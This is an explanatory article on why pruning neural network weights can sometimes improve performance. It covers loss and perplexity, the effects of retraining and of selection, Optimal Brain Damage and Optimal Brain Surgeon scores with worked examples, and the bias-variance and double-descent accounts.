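# Why removing some network parameters can improve performance: pruning, importance scores and the evidence that parameters contribute unequally

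## What pruning is and when a removal counts as an improvement

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating this many thousands of times. Pruning permanently removes some of the weights, usually by setting them to zero. Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s, mostly to save memory and computation, and they normally expect to lose some accuracy.

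Pruning sometimes raises a network's accuracy. This seems odd, because training adjusted the weights to reduce error, and deleting some of them should undo part of that work. Yet Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, surveyed 81 papers and found that light pruning can raise accuracy, a result that a large fraction of those papers had reproduced. Two papers from 2026 also report gains. In *Light-FMP*, a method for shrinking recommender systems (the software that picks which products or videos to show someone), accuracy rose when a quarter of the model was removed and fell when half or three quarters was removed. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, removing a small share of the weights slightly reduced the error of the smallest networks, which had 10,000 weights, and helped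 less at 50,000 and 100,000. Researchers have asked how deleting a trained weight should affect the error since at least *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1989 paper by Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla.

How surprising such a gain is depends on what the researchers did between the "before" and the "after", and on what they measured.

### The parts that can go

The smallest removable part is a single weight. It multiplies one number on its way to the next computation, so setting it to zero amounts to cutting a connection. A neuron adds up many such products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Deleting a neuron removes every weight leading into or out of it.

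Most current language models are transformers, a design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain step by step in *Transformers*. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it, in which better-matching tokens count more. A layer, or block, consists of several parallel heads followed by a feedforward network of neurons. In the original transformer, each list had 512 numbers, and a layer had eight heads of roughly 131,000 weights each and 2,048 feedforward neurons of about a thousand weights each. Today's models have from 12 to 96 or more layers. Each of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B has about 220 million weights, based on the sizes listed in *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). "Removing a part" can therefore mean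 removing anything from a single weight to a few percent of the whole model.

Removing a whole head or layer usually doesn't break the model, because each head and each feedforward network adds its output to a running total that passes through all the layers. Removing a head slightly changes the total that later layers receive, and if a whole layer is removed, the next layer receives the total from the layer before it unchanged.

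### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

The error that training reduces has a precise form, called the loss. For a language model, the loss on a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token probability 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers usually publish perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, illustrate it with a language of three words, red, green and blue, and a test text with four reds and then a blue. A model that gives each word probability 1/3 has a perplexity of 3, as if it faced three equal options every time. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89. Lower is better.

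Accuracy, the share of questions that a network gets right, is a cruder measure than loss. If a deletion lowers the probability of the right answer from 51% to 49% on a question with two options, the network now gets that question wrong, but the loss barely changes. A network can also become less confident in hundreds of answers that it still gets right, which raises the loss without changing accuracy. Jurafsky and Martin warn that better perplexity does not guarantee better results on a practical task, though the two usually improve together.

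A network's error also depends on which examples are used to calculate it. Training error is calculated on the examples used to set the weights, and test error on examples not used in training. How well a network does on examples it wasn't trained on is called its generalization. Training error is normally lower than test error because training fits the weights to the training examples, including any accidental features or wrong labels.

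### Pruning, ablation and retraining

Blalock and colleagues write a network as f(x; W), where x is the input and W the full list of weights. Pruning turns it into

f(x; M ⊙ W′)

Here M is a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, which sets every weight with a zero in the mask to zero. Sparsity is the share of zeros in M, so at 50% sparsity half the weights are removed. The dense model is the network before any weights are removed.

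The prime on W′ means that the surviving weights may no longer have their old values. In the standard recipe, an engineer trains the network, gives each part an importance score (a number meant to predict how much removing it would hurt performance), deletes the lowest-scoring parts and then trains the rest further, often in several rounds. This further training is called retraining or fine-tuning.

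Ablation is the same operation as pruning, but its purpose is to see what changes when a part is removed. A researcher switches the part off, by zeroing its output or replacing that output with its average, and then usually switches it back on. For both pruning and ablation, the cleanest measure is the removal effect, which is the loss after removal minus the loss before, measured on a stated dataset with the remaining weights unchanged. A negative value means that the removal helped.

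Many published gains are something other than a negative removal effect.

### Retraining after the removal

Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 test digits. An engineer deletes a tenth of its weights, and the mistakes rise to 60. After ten more passes through the training data they fall to 45, and the engineer concludes that pruning removed five mistakes. But nobody gave the unpruned network the same ten extra passes. If those passes would have reduced its mistakes to 40, pruning added five mistakes, which the extra training masked.

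Xu and colleagues trained a network with Llama-3.1-8B's architecture on 200 billion tokens of web text, after which its perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, was 9.0. They then removed half of its weights with a method called FLAP, which here cut attention heads and feedforward neurons, and perplexity rose to 57.0. Retraining on another 50 billion tokens lowered it to 7.97, better than before the removal. In units of loss, the removal raised the loss by 1.85 and the retraining lowered it by 1.97, a net improvement of 0.12.

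That 0.12 shouldn't be credited to the removal, because the dense model never got the additional 50 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues were testing whether pruning a big network beats training a small one from scratch, so their controls are small networks. One control had the same half-size shape as the pruned network, started from random weights and trained on all 250 billion tokens. It reached 8.82, also below the dense model's 9.0, so more training text was apparently enough for a network half the size to outperform the dense one without pruning.

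Retraining can substantially improve a pruned network's score even when the same weights stay removed. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, removed half the weights of LLaMA-3-8B and measured a perplexity of 9.14. Fine-tuning the pruned network on 131,072 text samples lowered it to 7.70. A repair that takes less computation and used 2,048 samples gave nearly the same result, 7.68. It adjusts one piece of the network at a time until its internal values match those of the unpruned model. The repair never uses the correct next words, so it is not strictly retraining. But it also changes the surviving weights, so a score taken afterwards no longer measures the effect of the removal alone.

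Retraining can also change how removals rank. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that choosing which weights to remove by the damage seen right after deletion assumes that performance before retraining predicts performance afterwards. It cites evidence that retraining can eliminate much of one method's early advantage over another.

### Where the gain shows up

Suppose someone deletes one layer from a language model without retraining it. The loss on the training text rises from 2.00 to 2.02, the loss on new text from the same sources falls from 2.30 to 2.28, and accuracy on a quiz of yes-or-no questions rises from 70% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with each other. The training loss got worse, as one would expect after undoing some of what training did. The loss on new text improved, so the smaller network generalizes a little better. The quiz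 tests a task the model wasn't trained for, and accuracy on it could have risen even if the loss on new text had gone up.

Pruning can improve a network on one measure and make it worse on another. The network that Xu and colleagues pruned with FLAP and retrained had better perplexity than the dense model, but its average accuracy over eight sets of questions was lower, at 66.5% against 68.6%. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026), the best layers to delete for perplexity differ from the best ones to delete for accuracy.

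*Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes a model of roughly 1.5 billion weights that solves three types of mathematical problem. Deleting one layer without any repair slightly raised the model's BLEU score, which measures how closely the generated text overlaps with a reference answer, on all three types (by 0.001, 0.010 and 0.005). On the first type, however, the share of correct solutions fell from 80% to 74%. When the researchers deleted the same layer on another computer, BLEU on that type fell by 0.0105 instead of rising by 0.001, so a gain of 0.001 is weak evidence of improvement.

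In an in-between case, the task stays the same but the examples are of a different kind from the training data, as when a network trained on photographs has to recognize the same objects in drawings. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) tests networks this way on five collections of images. On two of them, PACS and DomainNet, removing weights improved accuracy on the unfamiliar kind of image. This is a more demanding kind of generalization than doing better on new examples of the familiar kind, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

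### Choosing the part before or after seeing the score

Suppose a model has 100 attention heads, none of which affects its expected score on a test of 1,000 questions. Deleting any one head changes the outcome on 40 questions, and each change is equally likely to correct an answer or introduce an error. A deletion therefore typically raises or lowers the score by about six questions. A researcher who tries all 100 deletions and keeps the best one will gain about 16 correct answers on average, or 1.6 percentage points, if the deletions are independent. On 1,000 new questions, the expected gain from removing that same head is zero. The expected gain on the original test would also have been zero if the researcher had picked the head in advance.

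To avoid tuning a model to the test set, researchers usually try things out on a third set of examples, the development set. Jurafsky and Martin advise using the test set only once, or a very few times, when the model is finished, because repeated testing tunes the model to the test set even if no test example enters the training data.

The size of a reported improvement can depend on which results are compared. *Using deep learning for predicting cleansing quality of colon capsule endoscopy images* (2026) describes pruning a network that grades how clean the bowel is in pictures from a swallowed camera. The researchers divided their data into ten parts, or folds, measured accuracy on each, and pruned in twelve rounds. Average accuracy across the folds rose one point, from 79.2% before pruning to 80.2% after the seventh round, while the best single fold rose four points, from 84% to 88%.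 Even the one-point gain comes from a round that stands out partly because there were twelve to choose from.

A one-point difference in accuracy can be sampling error on a test of ordinary size. Xu and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of an accuracy score as √(a(1−a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n the number of questions. On their eight test sets, it ranges from 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. Two networks that answer the same questions share part of this error, so a comparison between them can be somewhat more precise. Blalock and colleagues found that the accuracy changes in pruning papers are often much smaller than one percentage point, and that hardly any of the papers report how much results vary from run to run.

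### Four places a gain could come from

When a pruned network scores higher than the dense one, there are four possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same experiment.

- Less fitting of noise: with fewer weights, the network reproduces fewer of the accidents and wrong labels in its training examples, and so does better on new ones.
- Extra training: the gain comes from the retraining that followed the removal, and the dense model would have improved at least as much with the same treatment.
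- A mismatch between the training goal and the measurement: a part that lowers the training loss, for instance by helping to predict the next word of web text, gets in the way of whatever the test measures.
- Selection luck: someone tried many removals on a limited number of test questions and kept the one that happened to score best.

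## What theory predicts when one trained weight is deleted

If training ended at a minimum of the training loss, setting one small weight to zero and leaving the others unchanged cannot lower that loss. A few lines of calculus prove this, which rules out the explanation that pruning helps by removing a bad weight that training overlooked. The same calculus shows where a gain could come from instead.

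### The loss near a minimum

Write the weights as a list w = (w₁, w₂, …) and the loss as L(w), and change each weight by a small amount δᵢ. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its slopes and curvatures there, gives

L(w + δ) = L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, and these slopes together form the gradient. The second derivatives hᵢⱼ form a matrix called the Hessian. A diagonal entry hᵢᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves when only weight i changes. An off-diagonal entry hᵢⱼ measures how much the slope along weight i changes when weight j changes.

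Deleting weight i means δᵢ = −wᵢ, with no change anywhere else. Nearly everything drops out, and the removal effect is approximately

−gᵢwᵢ + ½hᵢᵢwᵢ²

At a minimum of the loss, gᵢ is zero, since otherwise a small step down the slope would lower the loss. hᵢᵢ cannot be negative, because with zero slope and downward curvature a small move in either direction would lower the loss. The second-order estimate of the change in loss from deleting the weight is therefore ½hᵢᵢwᵢ², which is zero or positive.

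A cruder argument needs no approximation. A pruned network is a dense network with some weights set to zero. If training had found the global minimum of the training loss, deleting a weight of any size could not lower that loss, and retraining the pruned network could not bring its loss below the dense network's. Training is not guaranteed to find the global minimum, so the calculus argument assumes only a local minimum, a point that no small change improves on.

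With weight decay, training minimizes the loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)Σwᵢ², which pulls weights toward zero. Deleting weight i lowers the penalty by (λ/2)wᵢ². If deleting the weight cannot lower the sum of loss and penalty, it must raise the training loss by at least that amount.

### What the argument leaves open

This argument applies only to the loss on the training examples. On new examples the minimum usually lies somewhere else, so the slope gᵢ at the trained weights is not zero and −gᵢwᵢ can be negative. Deleting weight i lowers the loss on new examples whenever gᵢwᵢ is larger than ½hᵢᵢwᵢ². The loss along weight i is a parabola, and zero is a better value than wᵢ if the bottom of the parabola is closer to zero than to wᵢ. For example, if the best value for a weight is 0.2 and training set it to 1, deleting it is better than keeping it, although setting it to 0.2 would be better still.

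The same first-order term also explains how selection can pick a deletion that helps only by chance. Even if a weight has exactly the right value for the task, the loss on a particular set of 1,000 questions still has a small slope at that value, so deleting the weight can lower that loss if the change happens to be in the downhill direction.

The calculus does not apply to accuracy or a quiz score, because training didn't optimize either one. It also fails if the network is not at a minimum of the loss being measured, either because training stopped early or because the engineer measures loss on a different task.

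The second-order approximation can fail when the deleted weight is large. For example, a network with a single weight w might have the loss 3w⁴ − 7w³ + 4.5w². At w = 1 the slope is zero and the curvature is 3, so this is a local minimum, and the second-order formula predicts that deleting the weight will raise the loss by 1.5. Instead, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0, because there is a deeper minimum at w = 0, beyond a low ridge. The formula does not account for this minimum because it uses only the slope and curvature at w = 1.

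The other loophole is retraining, because the formula assumes that the surviving weights keep their values.

### Two scores from the second-order term

In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used the expansion to decide which weights to delete. They wanted to know how much the training loss would rise without each weight, and testing every deletion separately would have taken far too long. So they made three assumptions. Training has converged to a minimum, so the gradient term disappears. The loss is nearly quadratic, so the higher-order terms disappear. And the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs, so the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian disappear. What survives is an importance score for each weight:

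sᵢ = ½hᵢᵢwᵢ²

Computing the diagonal entries takes one extra backward pass through the network, about as much computation as a gradient. The full table would have been much harder to compute, because it has 6.5 million entries for a network of 2,600 weights. The network was then pruned and retrained in rounds, as in the standard recipe.

The third assumption is the weakest. Deleting weights i and j together changes the loss by an additional wᵢhᵢⱼwⱼ. This cross term can have either sign, so the total change can be larger or smaller than the sum of the two separate changes. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) accounts for the cross term by choosing all the deletions jointly.

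Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), kept the off-diagonal entries and asked a slightly different question. If weight q has to go, how should the other weights move to limit the damage? That means finding the change δ that minimizes ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ, subject to δ_q = −w_q. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier λ:

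½ δᵀHδ + λ(δ_q + w_q)

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives Hδ = −λe_q, where e_q is a list with a one in position q and zeros elsewhere. Hence δ = −λH⁻¹e_q, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. The constraint then fixes λ at w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq, so the best change is

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q

Putting this back into the quadratic gives the cost:

s_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

This is the Optimal Brain Surgeon score. The engineer deletes the weight with the lowest score and shifts the others by δ, without further training. The score is never higher than the Optimal Brain Damage score for the same weight, because the minimization includes the option of leaving the other weights unchanged.

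Deleting the smallest weights first is a special case of both methods. If every weight has the same curvature c and the off-diagonal entries are zero, both scores reduce to ½cw², and the correction to the other weights is zero. Networks need not meet these conditions. In a network with ReLU neurons, which turn negative sums into zero, doubling every weight leading into a neuron and halving every weight leading out of it leaves the outputs unchanged. This changes the weights' magnitudes, so it can change the order of deletion. The Brain Damage score stays the same, because doubling a weight divides its curvature by four.

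Ranking weights by magnitude gives the right order in some parts of some networks. For networks with one hidden layer, Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997) calculated in *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks* that ranking the weights into the output by Brain Damage score gives the same order as ranking them by magnitude. A weight between the input and a hidden neuron ranks by the product of its magnitude and that of the neuron's outgoing weight. This makes sense because the outgoing weight scales the incoming weight's effect on the output. The derivation assumes many training examples with statistically independent inputs.

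With Hassibi and Stork's approximation of the Hessian, neither score can identify a weight whose deletion would lower the loss. They calculate the Hessian from how sensitive the network's outputs are to each weight, and drop a term that depends on the remaining errors. The resulting matrix has no negative diagonal entries, so the predicted change in loss is never negative. Le Cun and colleagues mention the same simplification as an option for their own score.

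### A network with two weights

Take a network with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5 at a minimum of the training loss, with the Hessian

H = [[1, 3], [3, 10]]

and inverse

H⁻¹ = [[10, −3], [−3, 1]]

Measure the training loss from its minimum, so that the dense network has a loss of zero, and suppose the loss is exactly quadratic.

Magnitude pruning removes w₂, the smaller weight. The curvature along w₂ is 10, so the loss rises by ½ · 10 · 0.25 = 1.25. Optimal Brain Damage gives w₁ a score of 0.5 and w₂ a score of 1.25, so it removes w₁ and the loss rises by 0.5.

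The Brain Surgeon scores are 1/(2 · 10) = 0.05 for w₁ and 0.25/(2 · 1) = 0.125 for w₂. This method also removes w₁, and the correction moves w₂ from 0.5 to 0.8. The loss rises by only 0.05, a tenth of the increase without the correction. The off-diagonal 3 in the Hessian means that the two weights have overlapping effects, so a small increase in w₂ makes up for most of the effect of removing w₁.

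Deleting both weights raises the loss by 3.25, while the increases from deleting each one separately add up to 1.75. The difference is the cross term, 1 · 3 · 0.5 = 1.5. If the off-diagonal entries were −3 instead, deleting both would raise the loss by 0.25, less than deleting either one alone.

The calculations so far concern training loss. Suppose the loss on new examples has the same Hessian, but its minimum, also zero, is at (0.2, 0.5). Chance patterns in a limited training set could easily have pushed w₁ from 0.2 to 1. The dense network's test loss is ½ · 0.8² = 0.32, and deleting w₁ without adjusting w₂ lowers it to ½ · 0.2² = 0.02.

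| What the engineer does | Weights | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.32 |
| Deletes w₂ (magnitude) | (1, 0) | 1.25 | 0.37 |
| Deletes w₂, then retrains w₁ | (2.5, 0) | 0.125 | 0.445 |
| Deletes w₁ (Brain Damage) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Deletes w₁ and corrects w₂ (Brain Surgeon) | (0, 0.8) | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Deleting w₁ raises the training loss but lowers the test loss. This is possible because the test loss has a slope of 0.8 along w₁ at the trained weights. The first-order term is therefore −0.8, and the second-order term is +0.5, so the test loss changes by −0.3.

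In the last row of the table, Brain Surgeon's correction nearly eliminates the rise in training loss but loses most of the gain on new data, where the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.29. In an exactly quadratic problem, the correction gives the same weights as full retraining would. Retraining minimizes the training loss, so it also fits accidental patterns in the training data. The example was chosen to produce this result, and with a test minimum at (0.2, 0.8) the correction would have helped. But both scores estimate only the rise in training loss, which is a separate quantity from the improvement on new data.

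### The digit network

Le Cun and colleagues tested their score on a network trained to read digits, mostly handwritten ones from US mail, using about 9,300 images. The network had about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 weights, because many connections shared a weight. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights first raised the training loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion raised the loss too much to plot on the same graph.

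Le Cun and colleagues also compared the actual rise in loss with the predicted rise, which is the sum of the deleted weights' scores. The two agreed well until about 800 weights were gone, roughly 30% of the network, even though the prediction ignores all interactions between weights. Beyond that, the loss rose faster than predicted. They attributed this to the neglected cross terms, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and the neglected higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are deleted.

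With retraining, the error on both the training and test images stayed almost the same until about 60% of the weights (1,500) were deleted. This is evidence that the network had spare capacity, but not that deleting weights improved its performance. Le Cun and colleagues report that recognition accuracy rose slightly over the whole project, but they also redesigned and retrained the network, so the rise can't be attributed to deletion.

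Le Cun and colleagues got their most interesting gain from an earlier, larger version of the network, with about 10,000 weights. Charts of the scores showed that several large groups of weights were expendable, so they removed the second-to-last layer, which halved the number of weights. The squared error rose tenfold on the training images and by 50% on the test images, but the network misread a smaller share of the test digits.

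The theory explains why the training loss rose, as it must near a minimum, and allows that the loss on new images could have gone either way. The number of misread digits could fall even as squared error rose, because the right digit can still have the highest output. Le Cun and colleagues concluded that squared error was not the best thing to minimize for this task. They didn't report how much the misreadings dropped or whether they retrained the network after the cut, so this is only a suggestive anecdote about the mismatch between minimizing squared error and reading digits correctly.

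This redesign led to the 2,578-weight network. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues reported in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* that it misread 3.4% of its test digits.

### XOR, the MONK's problems and NETtalk

Hassibi and Stork began with a very small problem, XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They trained a network with nine weights until it made no errors. The three methods they compared, magnitude, Brain Damage and Brain Surgeon, each chose a different weight to delete. After Brain Surgeon deleted its weight and corrected the others, the network still solved XOR perfectly without retraining. After either of the other deletions, it could not relearn XOR, however long it trained. When they repeated the experiment from other starting points, magnitude and Brain Damage sometimes picked a good weight, but only Brain Surgeon did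 so every time.

The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian explain this. In every problem that Hassibi and Stork looked at, many of these entries were as large as the diagonal ones. They called it "wishful thinking" to expect retraining to fix a bad choice of weight. They may be right about a network with nine weights, where one wrong deletion can make the task impossible, but a network with thousands of spare weights has more ways to recover.

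The MONK's problems are three artificial classification tasks from a machine learning competition. The winning networks had 58, 39 and 39 weights and had already been trained with weight decay. Optimal Brain Surgeon cut them to 14, 15 and 4 weights without retraining, and their accuracy on new examples stayed at 100% for the first two tasks and 97.2% for the third. Hassibi and Stork argued that the network for the first task was then small enough for other methods to extract the logical rule behind the data.

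Hassibi and Stork reduced test error on NETtalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce English text. The original network had 18,000 weights, but they started from a smaller one with 5,546 weights and a test error of 5,259 on their scale. They pruned it to 2,438 weights, retrained it, and pruned it again to 1,560. The test error fell about 11%, to 4,701. They did not give the 5,546-weight network the same extra training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the improvement came from the pruning or the retraining.

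### Retraining can put noise back

In *Optimal Brain Surgeon* (1993), Hassibi, Stork and colleagues compared Brain Surgeon's correction with retraining. They trained a network with 64 weights on an artificial classification task with two overlapping categories, 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. They then pruned it one weight at a time, either with Brain Surgeon and its correction or with Brain Damage followed by 60 passes through the training data after each deletion.

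With Brain Surgeon, the test error fell steadily until 22 weights had been deleted, and then rose. With Brain Damage and retraining, it fluctuated and rose on average. Brain Surgeon also did better on a real task, predicting a control voltage in a photocopier. The dense network's error was 0.0124. After pruning to 34 weights, the error was 0.012 with Brain Surgeon and 0.023 with Brain Damage and retraining.

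Hassibi and colleagues think that retraining fitted the surviving weights to the noise in the training examples again. The Brain Surgeon correction uses how the network's outputs respond to each weight to keep those outputs close to their values before the deletion, and it does not use the correct answers. So it can remove a weight that had been fitting noise without making the remaining weights fit that noise.

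This does not contradict the two-weight example, where the correction brought back most of the test loss. That network was exactly at its training minimum, so the correction and retraining ended at the same place. The 64-weight network had not fully converged, because training it all the way took too long, so retraining could continue toward the minimum but the correction could not. The training error is also evidence of this, because it dropped below its original value in the first few rounds of Brain Damage, which by the calculus cannot happen at a true minimum.

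Hassibi and colleagues also pruned a network whose training they had stopped when its test error was lowest, a common way to avoid fitting noise. Brain Surgeon lowered the test error further, with the best result after 17 deletions, while Brain Damage with retraining did not do so consistently. This is good evidence that a network can still carry fitted noise after early stopping. Extra training cannot explain the improvement, because the Brain Surgeon runs had none. The size of the gain is less certain, because Hassibi and colleagues used the same 1,000 test examples to choose both the stopping point and the best number of deletions.

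### Networks that stop short of a minimum

Early stopping deliberately ends training before the gradient reaches zero, so the zero-gradient assumption no longer holds. *Early Brain Damage*, by Tresp, Neuneier and Zimmermann, therefore restores the gradient term to the score. The predicted change in loss from deleting a weight before it has converged is ½hᵢᵢwᵢ² − gᵢwᵢ. The paper adds ½gᵢ²/hᵢᵢ, the further drop in loss that the weight could still produce with more training. The total equals the Optimal Brain Damage score that the weight would have after converging.

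The corrected score was tested on three small public datasets of breast cancer diagnoses, diabetes diagnoses and Boston house prices. Each network was trained until its error on a validation set began to rise, then half of its weights were deleted and it was retrained until the validation error rose again. With the corrected score, test error fell by 4.1% on the cancer data and 5.4% on house prices, but rose by 1.4% on diabetes. The original Brain Damage score did slightly worse on all three. Extra training is a less likely explanation for the gains here than in most such experiments, because the dense networks had already reached the point where more training seemed to hurt. But the test sets held only 169 to 256 examples, so a 5% change averaged over five splits of the data is weak evidence.

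Today's large networks don't sit at a minimum either. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracks the size of the gradient computed over the whole training set. The gradient shrank during training for a small image task and for the language model BERT, as textbook theory predicts. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, even though the loss kept improving, and it grew for a network trained on ImageNet photographs.

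When the gradient isn't zero, the term −gᵢwᵢ matters most for small weights, because it shrinks in proportion to the weight while ½hᵢᵢwᵢ² shrinks with its square. Deleting a tiny weight can then lower even the training loss, if the loss falls as the weight moves toward zero. Gradient descent would have moved the weight in the same direction, so the gain amounts to a little extra training.

Curvature measurements also indicate that trained language models are not at a minimum of the loss. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 snapshots from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. Across model sizes and training settings, they found directions in which the loss curves downward, which cannot happen at a minimum. This downward curvature was usually less than a tenth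 of the strongest upward curvature. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found very large downward curvature in OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights. They measured it on Wikipedia text, without knowing what the model had trained on, and call the result only indicative.

Deleting a single weight can raise the loss even when the loss curves downward in some direction, because such directions typically combine many weights and a deletion moves only one. If the 10 in the two-weight Hessian is changed to 8, the loss curves downward in one direction, yet both diagonal entries are still positive. Deleting w₁ alone still raises the loss by 0.5, but deleting w₁ and moving w₂ from 0.5 to 0.875 lowers the loss by about 0.06 overall. Here too, the dense network could have achieved a larger improvement by moving both weights further in the same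 direction.

Newer methods differ in whether they keep the gradient in the formula. *Fast as CHITA* (2023) notes that early stopping can leave a nonzero gradient, and describes an earlier method, WoodTaylor, that estimates the gradient and includes it. *Beyond Size* (2023) also estimates and includes the gradient when it applies the Brain Surgeon derivation to language models. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) still assumes the gradient is negligible, as Hassibi and Stork did.

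The full Hessian of a model with eight billion weights would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to compute. SparseGPT, which according to *ROSE* (2026) adapts the Brain Surgeon framework to language models, works one layer at a time and so ignores the curvature that links layers. Granziol and Juarev measured the effect of ignoring it in a model with 600 million weights. They nudged all the weights at random and calculated how the gradient responded, first with the full Hessian and then with each layer's own block alone. The two results differed by 94% on average. Their test moved every layer at once, so it is more relevant to deleting weights throughout a model than to deleting one.

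Working layer by layer also changes the objective. As *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025) sets it out, the aim is to find new weights Ŵ for a layer that minimize

‖XW − XŴ‖²

where W holds the layer's original weights and X the inputs that reach the layer when the model reads a calibration set. The Hessian of this objective is simply 2XᵀX, which is cheap to compute. And the original weights are an exact minimum, with an error of zero, however badly or briefly anyone trained the model. The assumption that Le Cun, Denker and Solla had to make about training is now true by construction. The price is that the objective treats the dense model's outputs as the correct ones, including those that lead to wrong predictions. Any deletion that changes the layer's outputs on the calibration set counts as damage, even one that lowers the model's loss on real text.

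## Why fewer weights might do better on new data

Deleting w₁ from the two-weight network helped on new examples because chance had pushed that weight from 0.2 to 1. Every trained weight picks up some noise, and in linear regression we can calculate how much. This calculation gives the classical reason why a smaller model can do better on new data, and shows where that reasoning fails.

### The cost of keeping a weight

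In linear regression, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + ε

Least squares estimates the true weights β by minimizing the squared error on n training examples. Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1, the noise ε also has variance 1, and n is 100. In 100 examples the noise correlates slightly with each input by chance, so each estimate differs from its true value, typically by 1/√100 = 0.1. An error of e in a weight adds e² to the expected squared error on a new example. The estimation error in each weight we keep therefore adds about 0.01 to the expected test error, whatever the weight's true value.

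In this example, keeping the weight adds 0.01 to the test error. Dropping it adds β² instead, where β is the weight's true value, because the model loses the weight's contribution. If the true value is 0.05, dropping the weight adds 0.0025, a quarter as much as keeping it. Dropping is better whenever the true value is smaller than 0.1 in absolute size.

Each weight adds more error from fitted noise in a bigger model. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, give a general formula for this error. For Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs and noise variance 1, it is p/(n − p − 1) for a model with p weights fitted to n examples. The break-even size, below which removing a weight lowers the expected error, is then 1/√(n − p − 1). With 100 examples, that is 0.14 in a model with 50 weights and 0.33 in a model with 90.

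Fewer weights might do better on new data because of what statisticians call the bias-variance tradeoff. Variance is the error that comes from the weights depending on which training set was used. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over all possible training sets, for instance because the model lacks an input that matters. Dropping a weight lowers the variance and usually raises the bias. *Information-Theoretic Understanding of Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression* (Bu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar tradeoff for compressing a model after training. Compression raises the training error but lowers an upper bound on the gap between training and test error, so the test error can fall.

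In practice an engineer sees only the estimates, so the gain is harder to get. Take a weight whose true value is zero, and a rule that deletes any weight with an estimate smaller than 0.1. The rule deletes this weight 68% of the time, yet its expected squared error falls only from 0.010 to 0.008, because the estimates that survive are the ones furthest from the true value. Raising the cutoff to 0.2 lowers the expected squared error to 0.0026. But that rule also deletes a weight with a true value of 0.2 half the time, and each such deletion produces a squared error of 0.04. The rule reduces total error only if the model has more than about two useless weights for every weight of size 0.2.

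### Double descent

Networks with far more weights than training examples often do well on new data, even when they fit noisy training data perfectly, although by this account they should do terribly. They also often improve as they grow. As the number of weights increases, the test error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. It also occurs in linear regression, where one can follow it step by step.

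1. With few weights, adding one usually helps, because the model is still missing inputs that matter.
2. As the number of weights approaches the number of examples, the training data barely determine the weights. Small coincidences in the inputs then produce huge errors in the estimates.
3. When the two numbers are equal, exactly one set of weights fits every training example perfectly, including its noise. This point is the interpolation threshold.
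4. Beyond it, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, reaches the set with the smallest sum of squares if it starts from zero. With more weights to choose from, that set can fit the noise using many tiny weights, which do little harm on new examples.

The table continues the example with 100 training examples and independent Gaussian inputs. It assumes that the model includes every input that matters.

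| Weights | Error from fitted noise | Share of the signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0% |
| 90 | 10 | 0% |
| 100 | infinite | 0% |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

Noise harms a model with 1,000 weights as little as one with 10. But the larger model loses 90% of the signal, because the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly also spread the signal over irrelevant inputs. A larger model does better only if something offsets this loss. For example, the relevant inputs may vary more than the others, or the smaller model may leave some of the relevant inputs out.

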